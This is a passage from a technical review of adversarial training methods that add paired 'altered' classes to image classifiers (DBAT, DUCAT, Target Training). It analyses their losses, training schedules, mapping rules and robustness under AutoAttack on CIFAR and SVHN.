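One reason to use random targets is that they make the altered copies more varied. An untargeted attack tends to push an image toward whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, so the network might classify most altered cats as dogs. The class "altered cat" would then cover only a small part of what an attacker could produce.

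The other reason is that an untargeted attack can push an example into the paired class. Untargeted PGD raises $-\log p_y$, which only requires lowering the probability of "cat". Once a network has begun to recognize altered cats, an easy way to do this is to move the probability to "altered cat". Suppose the attack ends with 0.03 on "cat" and 0.93 on "altered cat". The attack's loss has risen to 3.5, but the altered copy's training label is also "altered cat". The network therefore already classifies it correctly, with a training loss of only 0.07, and the update barely changes the network.

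Excluding the true pair from the possible targets prevents this. Levi and Kontorovich mention the alternative of merging the pairs and running the untargeted attack on the $C$ natural classes. The same problem can distort tests of a finished network. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* found that it causes standard AutoAttack to greatly overstate the robustness of a related paired-class network.

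### Results with different training attacks

Levi and Kontorovich trained DBAT on CIFAR-10 with three attacks: one aimed at a random class, one aimed at the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, and untargeted PGD. They also tried random targets in ordinary adversarial training and in TRADES, which penalizes differences between the network's outputs for an image and its altered copy. They tested DBAT with AutoAttack, which had access to the mapping rule.

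| Method | Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBAT | Random target | 95.01% | 40.08% |
| DBAT | Least-likely target | 95.67% | 34.42% |
| DBAT | Untargeted | 92.18% | 44.13% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | Random target | about 88% | 45.94% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | Untargeted | 85.10% | 51.52% |
| TRADES | Random target | 85.99% | 52.32% |
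| TRADES | Untargeted | 84.92% | 53.08% |

Training on untargeted attacks produced the most robust of the three DBAT networks. It should have added little robustness if those attacks usually ended up in the paired class. Perhaps they end up there only some of the time, or perhaps the untargeted attack in this experiment used the merged classes. Levi and Kontorovich don't specify which version they ran.

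A simpler explanation for the results is that the attacks differ in strength. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the "dummy" classes, attacked an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD. The network kept 51.81% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 73.02% when the targets were random. Attacks aimed at the least likely class are probably weaker still, since that class is the hardest to reach. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that a single-step attack is much weaker when aimed at the least likely class than at the most confusing one. Training with weaker attacks should leave clean accuracy higher and robust accuracy lower, and the three DBAT networks follow this order.

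Changing $\lambda$ has a similar effect. With random targets and $\lambda = 0.5$, DBAT reached 95.70% clean accuracy and 34.56% under AutoAttack, almost exactly the result for least-likely targets. With $\lambda = 4$ it reached 93.24% and 44.47%, slightly better on both measures than untargeted training. Random targets therefore seem to give about one point more clean accuracy at similar robustness, but most of the difference between the training attacks is in where they fall on the same trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

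Compared with untargeted training, random targets raised DBAT's clean accuracy by 2.83 points and lowered its robust accuracy by 4.05. Ordinary adversarial training gained almost 3 points of clean accuracy and lost 5.58 points of robust accuracy. TRADES had the most favourable trade-off, gaining 1.07 points and losing 0.76. Levi and Kontorovich conclude that random targets reduce the robustness of the methods other than DBAT for only a marginal gain in clean accuracy, but the trade-off is similar for DBAT.

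Other work also suggests that random targets help preserve clean accuracy, even without extra classes. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) compared ResNet-50 networks trained on a mixture of clean images and one-step adversarial examples. Standard training gave 73.3% clean accuracy. Adversarial training with ordinary labels lowered this to 65.8% for untargeted examples and 68.3% for random targets. A version whose labels included information about the attack's target kept 69.4%. DBAT's labels leave out that information, since an altered cat image gets the same label whether the attack aimed at "dog" or "truck".

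DBAT's clean accuracy is almost 10 points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training with untargeted PGD. When both methods use random targets, which gives a better measure of what the adversarial classes themselves contribute, the lead shrinks to about 7 points and DBAT's robust accuracy is about 6 points lower.

The methods also differ in the images they train on. Half of every DBAT batch is clean, whereas ordinary adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues proposed it, uses only altered images. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that an ImageNet network was most robust when trained without clean images, beating the baseline by 18.3 points under a 2,000-step PGD attack. DBAT's clean images may therefore explain some of its lower robustness and some of its higher clean accuracy.

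The most informative control would keep DBAT's batches, attack and averaging but label both copies "cat". Levi and Kontorovich's ablations, which remove or change one part of the method, do not include this control. The ResNet-50 results suggest that adding clean images is not enough to prevent a loss of clean accuracy, but those networks were trained with a different attack.

### A second test of hard labels

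In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with the same hard labels. The network did surprisingly well on clean images and under ten-step PGD, the attack used in training, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. They concluded that it had overfitted to PGD, meaning it had learned to recognize adversarial examples from that one attack but had gained little general robustness.

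DBAT shows a milder form of this problem. Its accuracy is 54.61% under PGD and 40.08% under AutoAttack, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with about 3 points for ordinary adversarial training. Levi and Kontorovich attribute the gap to adversarial classes that contain only PGD examples. A hard label makes overfitting to PGD easy, because any trace that PGD reliably leaves in an image helps the network choose "altered cat" over "cat".

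It is unclear why one network collapsed and the other kept 40%. DBAT's random targets can't fully explain the difference, since DBAT with untargeted PGD reached 44.13%. The larger network may have helped, and the two groups may have handled the extra outputs differently when generating training examples. These results suggest that hard labels can produce real robustness, depending on the details of training.

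### Weight averaging, Cutout and cost

DBAT includes two general techniques that have nothing to do with the extra classes. Weight averaging combines the parameters from many points in training, which smooths out the fluctuations between updates. After $k$ earlier updates, the pseudocode computes the average $\bar{\theta}$ from the new parameters $\theta$ as

$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow \frac{k\,\bar{\theta} + \theta}{k+1}$$

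This average weights every update equally. In their appendix, however, Levi and Kontorovich describe an exponential moving average, which gives older parameters progressively less weight. The two methods can produce quite different networks, so anyone reproducing DBAT has to choose between them. In the pseudocode, the attack always uses the current parameters $\theta$, not the average.

The second technique, Cutout, blanks out a small square of each training image, here 8 pixels wide, so that the network cannot rely on any single detail. Removing both techniques lowered DBAT's clean accuracy by 2.21 points, to about 92.8%, and its robust accuracy by 3.55 points, to about 36.5%. Levi and Kontorovich did not report the effect of each technique separately. Most of DBAT's clean accuracy does not depend on them, although they contribute about as much as random targets do.

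The extra classes add few parameters because only the last layer doubles in size. On CIFAR-100, this adds about 64,000 parameters, or 0.13% of the total. That is 640 per added class, so CIFAR-10 needs about 6,400.

Training takes up to 2–3% longer than TRADES for tasks with 10 to 100 classes. Levi and Kontorovich ran everything on a single consumer graphics card. As in other forms of adversarial training, most of the computing time goes into generating adversarial examples. Ten PGD steps require ten forward and backward passes per image, and the update adds one pass for the clean image and one for the altered copy. TRADES also processes both copies, so the difference is small. Methods that train only on altered images use eleven passes instead of twelve. When Wang and colleagues added paired classes to four existing methods, training time rose by an average of 12.9%.

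### Plots of the twenty classes

To see how DBAT arranges its classes, Levi and Kontorovich plotted the network's outputs for clean and altered CIFAR-10 test images with t-SNE, which places points on a flat map so that images with similar outputs usually land close together. The clean images form separate clusters for the ten natural classes, and the altered images form clusters for the ten adversarial classes. Clean and altered images hardly mix. An image in the wrong cluster is usually among images of its own kind, such as an altered cat among altered dogs. An earlier version of the paper shows similar clusters for the network's internal features, the values from which it computes its outputs.

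The plots confirm that the network learned its training labels. They are weaker evidence for the hypothesis behind DBAT, that the altered images of a class form their own distribution. Training rewarded the network for separating altered and unaltered images, so the two would be separate in the plots even if they differed only by a faint trace of the attack.

The gaps between the clusters are also weak evidence of robustness. t-SNE mainly preserves which points are neighbours, so a wide gap on the map need not mean a large difference in the network's outputs. Even a large difference in outputs may come from a tiny change in pixel values.

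The map shows only one of the many altered images that an attacker could make from each original, and a stronger attack could produce one that falls in a different cluster. AutoAttack moves about 58% of DBAT's correctly classified test images into the wrong pair.

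## Training with labels shared between paired classes

DUmmy Classes-based Adversarial Training (DUCAT), which Wang and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in 2025, also doubles the classes but separates clean and altered images less strictly. It uses two-hot labels, which can divide their weight between a natural class and its paired adversarial class. For example, a clean picture of a cat gets a label mostly for "cat" and partly for "altered cat". DUCAT introduces these labels after a long period of ordinary adversarial training.

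Wang and colleagues argue that treating a clean image and its altered copy as completely different is as excessive as treating them as the same. When an image is too hard for the network to put in its main class, the paired class is a better fallback than an unrelated one, because the mapping rule still turns it into the right answer.

### The two-hot label and the loss

Let $\mathbf{y}$ be an ordinary hard label, a list of $C$ numbers with a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. The two-hot label with weight $\beta$ is a list of $2C$ numbers:

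$$\ell(\mathbf{y}, \beta) = \left(\beta\,\mathbf{y},\; (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{y}\right)$$

The two halves of the two-hot label add up to $\mathbf{y}$, so no weight goes to a wrong natural class. This differs from label smoothing, a common technique that makes a network less confident by moving a little of the label's weight to the wrong classes.

For an image $x$ of class $y$ and its altered copy $x'$, the DUCAT loss is

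$$-\alpha\left[\beta_1 \log p_y(x) + (1-\beta_1)\log p_{y+C}(x)\right] - (1-\alpha)\left[\beta_2 \log p_{y+C}(x') + (1-\beta_2)\log p_y(x')\right]$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the clean image counts relative to the altered copy. $\beta_1$ is the share of the clean image's label assigned to its natural class, and $\beta_2$ is the share of the altered copy's label assigned to its adversarial class. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both 1, the expression becomes DBAT's loss up to a constant factor, with $\lambda = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$.

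The defaults are $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta_1 = 0.75$ and $\beta_2 = 1$. A clean cat therefore has 0.75 of its label on "cat" and 0.25 on "altered cat", while an altered cat has a hard label of "altered cat".

This default is less soft than the argument for it. Before turning to cross-entropy, Wang and colleagues define a simpler loss that only counts wrong predictions, using the same weights. Leaving out $\alpha$, it assigns these costs:

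| Prediction | Cost for a clean cat | Cost for an altered cat |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.25 | 1 |
| Altered cat | 0.75 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 |

Choosing the paired class carries a lower penalty than other wrong answers only when the image is clean. If the classifier labels an altered cat "cat", the answer is correct after mapping, but the penalty is the same as for "dog".

Under cross-entropy, the push on each logit (the negative gradient) is the label's weight on that class minus the predicted probability. The table reuses the made-up probabilities for the clean picture in the DBAT example.

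| Class | Probability | Push with a hard label | Push with a two-hot label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90 | up 0.10 | down 0.15 |
| Altered cat | 0.03 | down 0.03 | up 0.22 |
| Dog | 0.04 | down 0.04 | down 0.04 |
| All others | 0.03 | down 0.03 | down 0.03 |

The two labels penalize the wrong classes by the same amount. They differ only within the pair, where the two-hot label moves probability from "cat" to "altered cat" even though the picture is clean and the prediction is right.

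### The gap between the paired scores

The pushes on a clean image vanish only when the probabilities equal the label, at 0.75 for the natural class and 0.25 for its pair. The softmax divides both by the same sum, so their ratio depends only on the difference between the two logits:

$$z_y - z_{y+C} = \ln\frac{p_y}{p_{y+C}} = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

The loss is lowest when the gap between the paired classes' logits is $\ln(\beta_1/(1-\beta_1))$. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is ideal. With an even split, which is in effect what Lindqvist's basic Target Training uses, the ideal gap is zero. DUCAT's loss does not limit how far the paired classes' logits can rise above that of an unrelated class such as "dog", whose label weight is zero.

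The figure of 1.10 is calculated from the loss on a single clean image, not measured. A real network's value will differ, partly because altered copies of the image with only slightly different pixel values have a different label.

Still, such a small gap should affect the first steps of an attack. Suppose a clean cat has probabilities of 0.74 for "cat", 0.24 for "altered cat", 0.015 for "dog" and 0.005 for everything else. The logit for "cat" is then 1.1 higher than the logit for "altered cat" and 3.9 higher than the logit for "dog". An untargeted attack that raises $-\log p_y$ over all $2C$ outputs pushes the "cat" logit down with a weight of 0.26, and pushes "altered cat" up with a weight of 0.24 and "dog" with a weight of 0.015. About 92% of the upward push therefore goes to the paired class. The attack changes pixels rather than logits, so its direction also depends on how strongly the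 pixels affect each logit.

The lead over "altered cat" is also easy to remove. If it were a weighted sum of CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values, with weights averaging 0.02 in size, one PGD step of 2/255 could reduce it by about 0.48, and three steps would be enough to make "altered cat" the top class. Under the same assumption, the full budget of 8/255 could reduce the 3.9 lead over "dog" by only 1.9.

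Once the image has crossed into "altered cat", the attack can keep raising its loss without getting any closer to a wrong final answer. Attacks on the natural label alone therefore overstate DUCAT's robustness. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* cut DUCAT's reported robustness on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 29.52% by attacking both classes of the pair. The small gap is probably only part of the reason, because the hard label on altered copies also trains the network to raise its score for "altered cat" under attack.

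### The late start

A full DUCAT run takes 130 epochs, or passes through the training images. The network has $2C$ outputs throughout, but on CIFAR-10 the first 105 epochs are ordinary adversarial training on altered images alone, so an altered image of a cat is labeled "cat". Because no image has an adversarial label yet, training only pushes the extra logits down. For the last 25 epochs, DUCAT adds the clean images and switches to the new labels.

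For most of its training, DUCAT teaches the network to label an altered cat "cat", and then it changes the target label. By that point the network has learned features that withstand PGD. Some of DUCAT's robustness may therefore come from this ordinary phase rather than from the paired classes, though this is an inference from the training schedule.

The results depend heavily on the epoch at which the labels are introduced. When Wang and colleagues introduced them at epoch 100 instead of 105, the network overfitted to PGD-10, the ten-step attack used in training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was up to 20 points lower than under PGD-10. Starting at epoch 120 left the network too little time to learn the new classes, which lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

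The learning rate, which scales every change to the parameters, may explain why just five epochs out of 130 make such a surprising difference. It starts at 0.1, then falls to 0.01 at epoch 100 and 0.001 at epoch 105. On CIFAR-10, training with the new labels starts at epoch 105 by default, so the network learns them only in very small steps. Starting at epoch 100 adds five epochs with steps ten times as large, which may be enough for the network to learn whatever trace PGD leaves in an image. The ablation on the start epoch does not separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the extra epochs.

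Wang and colleagues still start using the new labels at epoch 100 on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Some CIFAR-100 results show the same symptom. For MART, an adversarial training method that extends TRADES, the gap between accuracy under PGD-10 and under AutoAttack grew from 5.6 points to 14.3 points when DUCAT was added.

Because DUCAT introduces the labels so late, it can also fine-tune an existing robust network. A developer takes a network from ordinary adversarial training at around epoch 100, doubles its last layer and continues with DUCAT to epoch 130. This takes less than a quarter of the epochs of a full run. The added outputs start out untrained, whereas in a full run, training has already pushed them down for 105 epochs when the labels come in. Given how sensitive the result is to the start epoch, the learning rate at which training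 resumes probably needs to be chosen carefully too.

### The effect of the three weights

Wang and colleagues varied each weight separately on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

| Weight | Effect of raising it | Best range or value |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_1$, share of a clean label on the natural class | higher clean accuracy, lower robust accuracy | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| $\beta_2$, share of an altered copy's label on the adversarial class | higher robust accuracy, lower clean accuracy | 0.9 to 1 |
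| $\alpha$, weight of the clean images | higher clean accuracy, lower robust accuracy | about 0.5 |

Changing $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ had only mild effects as long as each kind of image kept most of its label on its own class. Wang and colleagues suggest that higher values of $\beta_2$ work best because altered images are harder to learn than clean ones, even when they have their own classes. They advise against tuning $\alpha$, since the split labels already strike a balance.

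Adjusting any of the three weights still trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation, although their paper's title is about breaking the trade-off. They also note that DUCAT's clean accuracy remains below the roughly 95% that a ResNet-18 reaches on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training.

The drop in robust accuracy at high $\beta_1$ may come from the attacks used to measure it rather than from a weaker network. The ideal gap between the paired logits of a clean image is 0.85 when $\beta_1$ is 0.7 and 1.39 when it is 0.8, and it grows without limit as $\beta_1$ approaches 1. With a larger gap, an attack must change the logits more to move the image into the paired class. Wang and colleagues used attacks that did not take the mapping rule into account. Such attacks do less harm when the paired class is easy to reach, because the rule maps that class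 back to the correct one. An ablation with an attack on both classes of the pair would show whether 0.75 is still a good choice.

### Why hard labels collapsed in one experiment

Wang and colleagues adopted two-hot labels because, in a preliminary test, a ResNet-18 trained with hard labels did well under PGD-10 but collapsed under AutoAttack. DBAT uses the same hard labels, yet it kept 40.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. A tougher evaluation cannot explain the collapse, because Levi and Kontorovich gave AutoAttack access to the mapping rule when they tested DBAT, while the attacker in Wang and colleagues' threat model does not have it.

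The two experiments differ in many other ways:

| | Hard-label test | DBAT |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 |
| Training attack | ten-step PGD, untargeted | ten-step PGD, random targets |
| Length of training | 130 epochs | up to 200 epochs |
| Cuts in the learning rate | epochs 100 and 105 | epochs 50 and 150 |
| Weight averaging and Cutout | no | yes |
| Choice of the final network | highest accuracy under PGD-10 | early stopping on a validation set |

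Neither group tried the other's setup, so any explanation is an inference. Random targets and averaging are the easiest factors to assess. DBAT did not collapse when Levi and Kontorovich removed either one, so neither factor alone can explain a collapse. The two could still matter in combination, since Levi and Kontorovich never removed both at once.

How the attack treats the extra outputs could matter more than whether it is targeted. An untargeted attack over all $2C$ outputs can end up in the paired class, and the network learns little from the resulting examples. Wang and colleagues' formula for DUCAT's training attack restricts the search for a wrong answer to the $C$ natural classes, which would avoid this. However, their pseudocode runs the attack on the doubled network without specifying which outputs it uses.

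The schedule could also explain the collapse. Starting DUCAT only five epochs early led to a gap of up to 20 points, so introducing hard labels too soon might well cause a larger one. Wang and colleagues don't say when the new labels began in the hard-label test. The ablation on $\beta_1$ supports this explanation. With $\beta_2$ at its default of 1, raising $\beta_1$ toward 1 brings DUCAT closer to hard-label training with a late start, and they describe the effect of $\beta_1$ as mild. If that holds all the way to 1, the hard labels alone did not cause the collapse.

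DBAT trains with hard labels from its first epoch, at a high learning rate, and keeps part of its robustness, so starting early does not always eliminate it. Unlike DBAT, DUCAT changes the label of an altered image partway through training, and the network may adapt most quickly by learning to detect traces of PGD in the image rather than by rebuilding its features.

The way the final network was chosen may have made the result look worse. Wang and colleagues report each run at the epoch with the highest PGD-10 accuracy, so AutoAttack does not influence the choice. But when a run is overfitting to PGD-10, this rule tends to pick an epoch where the network has overfitted most. Reporting AutoAttack accuracy at several epochs would show how much of the collapse comes from this choice.

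### Weak results with TRADES

Wang and colleagues added DUCAT to four other forms of adversarial training: PGD-AT, the method of Mądry and colleagues; TRADES; MART, which adds a stability penalty aimed at misclassified images; and Consistency-AT, which trains the model to give similar outputs on attacked versions of two random variations of the same image, such as different crops. The table shows the resulting change in a ResNet-18's clean accuracy, in percentage points.

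| Base method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | +5.89 | +14.15 | +9.86 |
| Consistency-AT | +6.09 | +13.76 | +13.10 |
| MART | +2.72 | +6.90 | +3.67 |
| TRADES | −1.93 | +0.02 | +0.15 |

With TRADES, DUCAT lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.67% to 77.74% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only about half a point. On a larger network, WRN-28-10, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.73 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.90, a result that looks more like a shift along the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than an improvement.

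Wang and colleagues attribute this to how TRADES makes its training examples. The other three methods use PGD-10 on the label, while TRADES searches for the altered image whose output differs most from the clean image's output. They argue that such images reflect where the decision boundary lies more than what altered images of a class have in common, so they form a poor basis for an adversarial class.

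MART's results count against this explanation. MART uses the same PGD-10 examples as PGD-AT, but its clean accuracy rose less than half as much on all three datasets.

The stability penalty fits the pattern better, although Wang and colleagues do not propose it as the cause. TRADES penalizes any difference between the outputs for an image and its altered copy, while DUCAT's labels require those outputs to differ greatly. Suppose the network gives a clean cat image 0.75 for "cat" and 0.25 for "altered cat", and gives the altered copy 0.05 and 0.95. Both outputs are close to their labels, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is about 1.7. TRADES usually multiplies this divergence by 6, which makes the penalty about 10, far more than the cross-entropy loss on either image.

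If the combined method applies the penalty to all $2C$ outputs, TRADES and DUCAT therefore have conflicting objectives. MART concentrates its penalty on misclassified images, so the conflict should be weaker. Consistency-AT compares attacked images with each other, and these have the same DUCAT label, so there should be no conflict. The gains in the table follow this order. They are much larger for the two methods that avoid the conflict than for MART, and larger for MART than for TRADES. A simple test would be to add each pair's probabilities before computing the penalty. In the example, both sums are 1, so the penalty would be zero.

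### Added training time

DUCAT lengthened training by less than 20% with each of the four methods. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger last layer. On CIFAR-10, though, doubling that layer adds only about 5,000 parameters to a ResNet-18's roughly 11 million.

The clean images probably account for more of the extra time, at least with PGD-AT. As in DBAT, they raise the number of passes per image from eleven to twelve, or about 9% more. A CIFAR-10 run needs this extra pass only in the last 25 epochs, so the whole run should take less than 2% longer.

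## Turning paired scores into one natural class

The mapping rule turns the $2C$ scores into one natural class. It has no adjustable parameters, so a developer can replace it without retraining the network. DBAT, DUCAT and Target Training each came with a differently worded rule, but two of the three rules always give the same answer.

### Two rules with the same result

For DUCAT, Wang and colleagues take the class $g$ with the largest of the $2C$ scores and subtract $C$ if it falls in the second half:

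$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } g \le C \\ g - C & \text{if } g > C \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } g = \arg\max_{1 \le k \le 2C} z_k$$

On CIFAR-10, for example, if class 14 ("altered cat") has the top score, subtracting 10 gives class 4 ("cat"). The subtraction works only because class $k + C$ is the partner of class $k$. Wang and colleagues point out that a developer could number the adversarial classes in any order. A lookup table would then replace the subtraction.

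For DBAT, Levi and Kontorovich take the larger score in each pair and then choose the pair with the highest result:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le C} \; \max(z_i, z_{i+C})$$

They apply this rule to probabilities, while DUCAT's rule uses logits. The softmax keeps scores in the same order, so the prediction is the same.

The two rules agree whenever one class $g$ alone has the largest of the $2C$ scores. If $g$ is in the pair for natural class $i$, subtraction gives $i$. DBAT's rule compares the larger score from each pair, and it also gives $i$ because $z_g$ is higher than every score in the other pairs.

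The two rules can give different classes when there is a tie between pairs, but not when the tie is within a pair, because both classes in a pair map to the same natural class. Suppose a two-class network gives its natural classes probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and their partners 0.4 and 0.1. Software that returns the first of several equal maxima gives class 2 under the subtraction rule and class 1 under DBAT's rule. Exact ties should be rare in practice, so the two are in effect the same maximum rule.

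### Adding the paired probabilities

Target Training instead adds the two probabilities in each pair. An image cannot be both "cat" and "altered cat", so if the network's probabilities were accurate, the sum of these two would be the chance that the image shows a cat.

In terms of logits, the sum is

$$\log(p_i + p_{i+C}) = \log\left(e^{z_i} + e^{z_{i+C}}\right) - \log \sum_{j=1}^{2C} e^{z_j}$$

The last term is the same for every pair, so it cannot affect which pair wins. Adding probabilities is therefore equivalent to comparing the pairs by the first term, a function called log-sum-exp. It is a smooth version of the maximum:

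$$\log(e^a + e^b) = \max(a, b) + \log\left(1 + e^{-|a-b|}\right)$$

The added term is close to zero when one score is far above the other, and reaches $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when they are equal. Compared with the maximum rule, the sum rule thus gives a bonus of up to 0.69 to pairs whose scores are close together. That bonus can change the prediction, as in this three-class example:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
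|---|---|---|---|
| Natural class | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial class | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Larger of the two | **0.30** | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Sum of the two | 0.32 | **0.45** | 0.23 |

The maximum rule predicts class 1 and the sum rule predicts class 2. They differ because the network gives class 2 a fairly high total probability but splits it between the clean and adversarial labels, and the maximum rule ignores the smaller probability in each pair.

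The two rules can disagree only when the network is uncertain. If one output has more than half of the total probability, no other pair can have a larger sum, so the rules agree. When they disagree, the highest probability must be less than twice the highest one in the pair with the largest sum, because the bonus is at most $\ln 2$.

Disagreements between the two rules seem to matter little on clean images. Levi and Kontorovich measured 95.01% clean accuracy for DBAT on CIFAR-10 under both rules. The sum rule's accuracy was 0.01 points lower on SVHN and 0.11 points lower on CIFAR-100.

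Levi and Kontorovich also tested the mean of the paired probabilities. Since each mean is half of the corresponding sum, the same pair always scores highest, and the clean accuracies for sum and mean are identical on all three datasets. They suggest that a defender could switch among the maximum, mean, median, logarithm, exponential and other functions while the classifier is in use. This offers less variety than it seems to, because the median of two numbers is their mean, and applying a logarithm or an exponential to the merged scores leaves their order unchanged.

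Adding raw logits would be a mistake, because it amounts to multiplying the probabilities, and one very low probability can make a pair lose even if the other is high. Suppose a network gives a picture 0.90 for "cat", 0.001 for "altered cat", 0.05 for "dog" and 0.04 for "altered dog". The products are 0.0009 for the cat pair and 0.002 for the dog pair, so the prediction would be "dog". Hard labels make such lopsided pairs likely, because they train the network to push one of the two scores down.

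The sum rule also works with more than two classes per group. For a network with separate adversarial classes for two kinds of attack, Lindqvist adds three probabilities, $p_i + p_{i+C} + p_{i+2C}$. The largest possible bonus then rises to $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

### Measured robustness under each rule

Levi and Kontorovich ran AutoAttack on DBAT with each mapping rule, giving the attack access to the rule in use.

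| Mapping rule | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 40.08% | 40.49% | 18.17% |
| Sum | 39.81% | 36.00% | 18.08% |
| Mean | 39.93% | 35.84% | 18.49% |

The sum and mean rules give the same prediction for every possible image, so an altered image that fools one also fools the other. Their true accuracy under the worst attack must therefore be equal. The gaps of 0.12, 0.16 and 0.41 points between them can only come from the attack's search, which found slightly different sets of images.

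The search might differ for at least two reasons. AutoAttack starts some of its attacks at random points, and in a separate test with five random restarts, Levi and Kontorovich found that results varied by about 0.2 points. Depending on how the attack code uses the scores, halving them can also change the gradients of a cross-entropy loss and send the search along another path.

The gap of about 4.5 points between maximum and sum on SVHN is harder to interpret. Some of it may be real, since an attacker can look for uncertain images on which the two rules disagree. But the maximum rule may also be harder to attack with gradients, because it passes the gradient through only the larger score in each pair. A step that lowers "cat" then ignores any rise in "altered cat", whereas the sum rule passes the gradient through both scores. If this is the main reason for the gap, the 40.49% on SVHN is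 too high, and attacking the sum rule only reveals a weakness that the network has under either rule.

A simple check would be to apply the maximum rule to the altered images that fooled the sum rule, but Levi and Kontorovich do not report doing this. They did replace the maximum with log-sum-exp to rule out numerical problems, and the results changed by no more than about 0.22 points. If they applied log-sum-exp to the logits, this was equivalent to the sum rule, and the small change fits the CIFAR-10 column much better than the SVHN column.

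### The pair margin

For an ordinary classifier, the margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. The prediction is right when the margin is positive. With paired classes this test is too strict, because it counts "altered cat" as a wrong answer for a cat. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* uses a margin that treats the pair as a unit:

$$m(x) = \max(z_y, z_{y+C}) - \max_{k \notin \{y,\, y+C\}} z_k$$

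The pair margin $m(x)$ is the larger score of the true pair minus the largest score outside that pair. Under the maximum rule, the prediction is right when $m(x) > 0$ and wrong when $m(x) < 0$. An attack on the complete classifier therefore has to make some score outside the true pair exceed both scores in it.

The pair margin is never smaller than the ordinary margin, and it can be much larger. In the earlier example, an untargeted attack leaves a picture with 0.03 for "cat" and 0.93 for "altered cat". The ordinary margin is $\ln(0.03/0.93) \approx -3.4$, which looks like a clear success for the attacker. But the other classes share only the remaining 0.04, so the pair margin is at least $\ln(0.93/0.04) \approx 3.1$, and the final prediction is still "cat".

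The sum rule has a similar margin, with log-sum-exp replacing the maximum in every pair. The two margins differ by at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so a pair margin above $\ln 2$ guarantees a correct prediction under both rules.

### Boundaries inside a pair

The $2C$ scores divide the space of images into regions. Let $R_k$ be the region in which class $k$ has the highest score. An ordinary classifier is robust on an image if every permitted alteration stays in the region of the correct class. With paired classes, the alterations only have to stay in the union of two regions:

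$$B_\epsilon(x) \subseteq R_y \cup R_{y+C}$$

Here $B_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of all images within the perturbation budget of $x$, often called the epsilon-ball, though it is a box under $L_\infty$. The boundary between $R_y$ and $R_{y+C}$ is allowed to cross this set because the mapping rule merges the two classes.

A toy example with one input value $t$ shows how this can help. Suppose the logits are $1 - t$ for "cat", 0.7 for "altered cat" and $t - 0.7$ for "dog", and the logit for "altered dog" is always far lower. The original image is at $t = 0$.

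| $t$ | Cat | Altered cat | Dog | Ordinary margin | Pair margin | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 | cat |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | cat |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.4 | cat |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −1.3 | −0.1 | dog |

The top class changes to "altered cat" at $t = 0.3$, but the final prediction stays "cat" up to $t = 1.4$. With a budget of 1, the classifier is robust on this image. Without the "altered cat" class, "dog" would overtake "cat" at $t = 0.85$, and an attacker could succeed within the same budget.

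The adversarial region has to cover whatever part of the box lies outside the natural region. Levi and Kontorovich took 1,000 SVHN images and moved each one in 1,000 random directions until a normally trained ResNet-18 changed its prediction. Most images were very close to a boundary. If DBAT leaves the natural boundaries roughly where ordinary training puts them, many boxes will extend past those boundaries, and robustness on those images will depend on the adversarial classes.

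The union condition is also demanding because it requires "cat" or "altered cat" to have the highest score everywhere in the box, including at points that the training attack never reaches. DBAT trains on the original image and one altered copy at a time, so its loss does not directly control the scores at points between them.

### The maximum rule as a maxout layer

Merging scores by taking their maximum is an older idea in neural networks. *Maxout Networks (2013)* introduced the maxout unit, which computes several linear functions of its inputs and outputs the largest. Each logit of a paired-class network is a linear function of the features $h$, the values that the rest of the network computes from the image. Under the maximum rule, the merged score of natural class $i$ is therefore

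$$s_i(h) = \max\left(w_i \cdot h + b_i,\; w_{i+C} \cdot h + b_{i+C}\right)$$

where the $w$ and $b$ are the weights and offsets of the last layer. This is exactly a maxout unit with two pieces. DBAT and DUCAT networks are thus $C$-class classifiers whose output layer consists of two-piece maxout units.

The second piece adds some flexibility. In the space of features, the region where one linear function exceeds all the others is convex, so a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A natural class with two linear functions gets the union of two convex regions, which can have a dent or even consist of separate parts. It is uncertain how much this helps, since the earlier layers can already bend the space of images in complicated ways. *Three Decades of Activations (2024)*, a survey of the functions used in neural networks, reports that some experiments favour maxout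 and others favour the simpler and faster rectified linear unit, which is a maxout unit with one of its two pieces fixed at zero.

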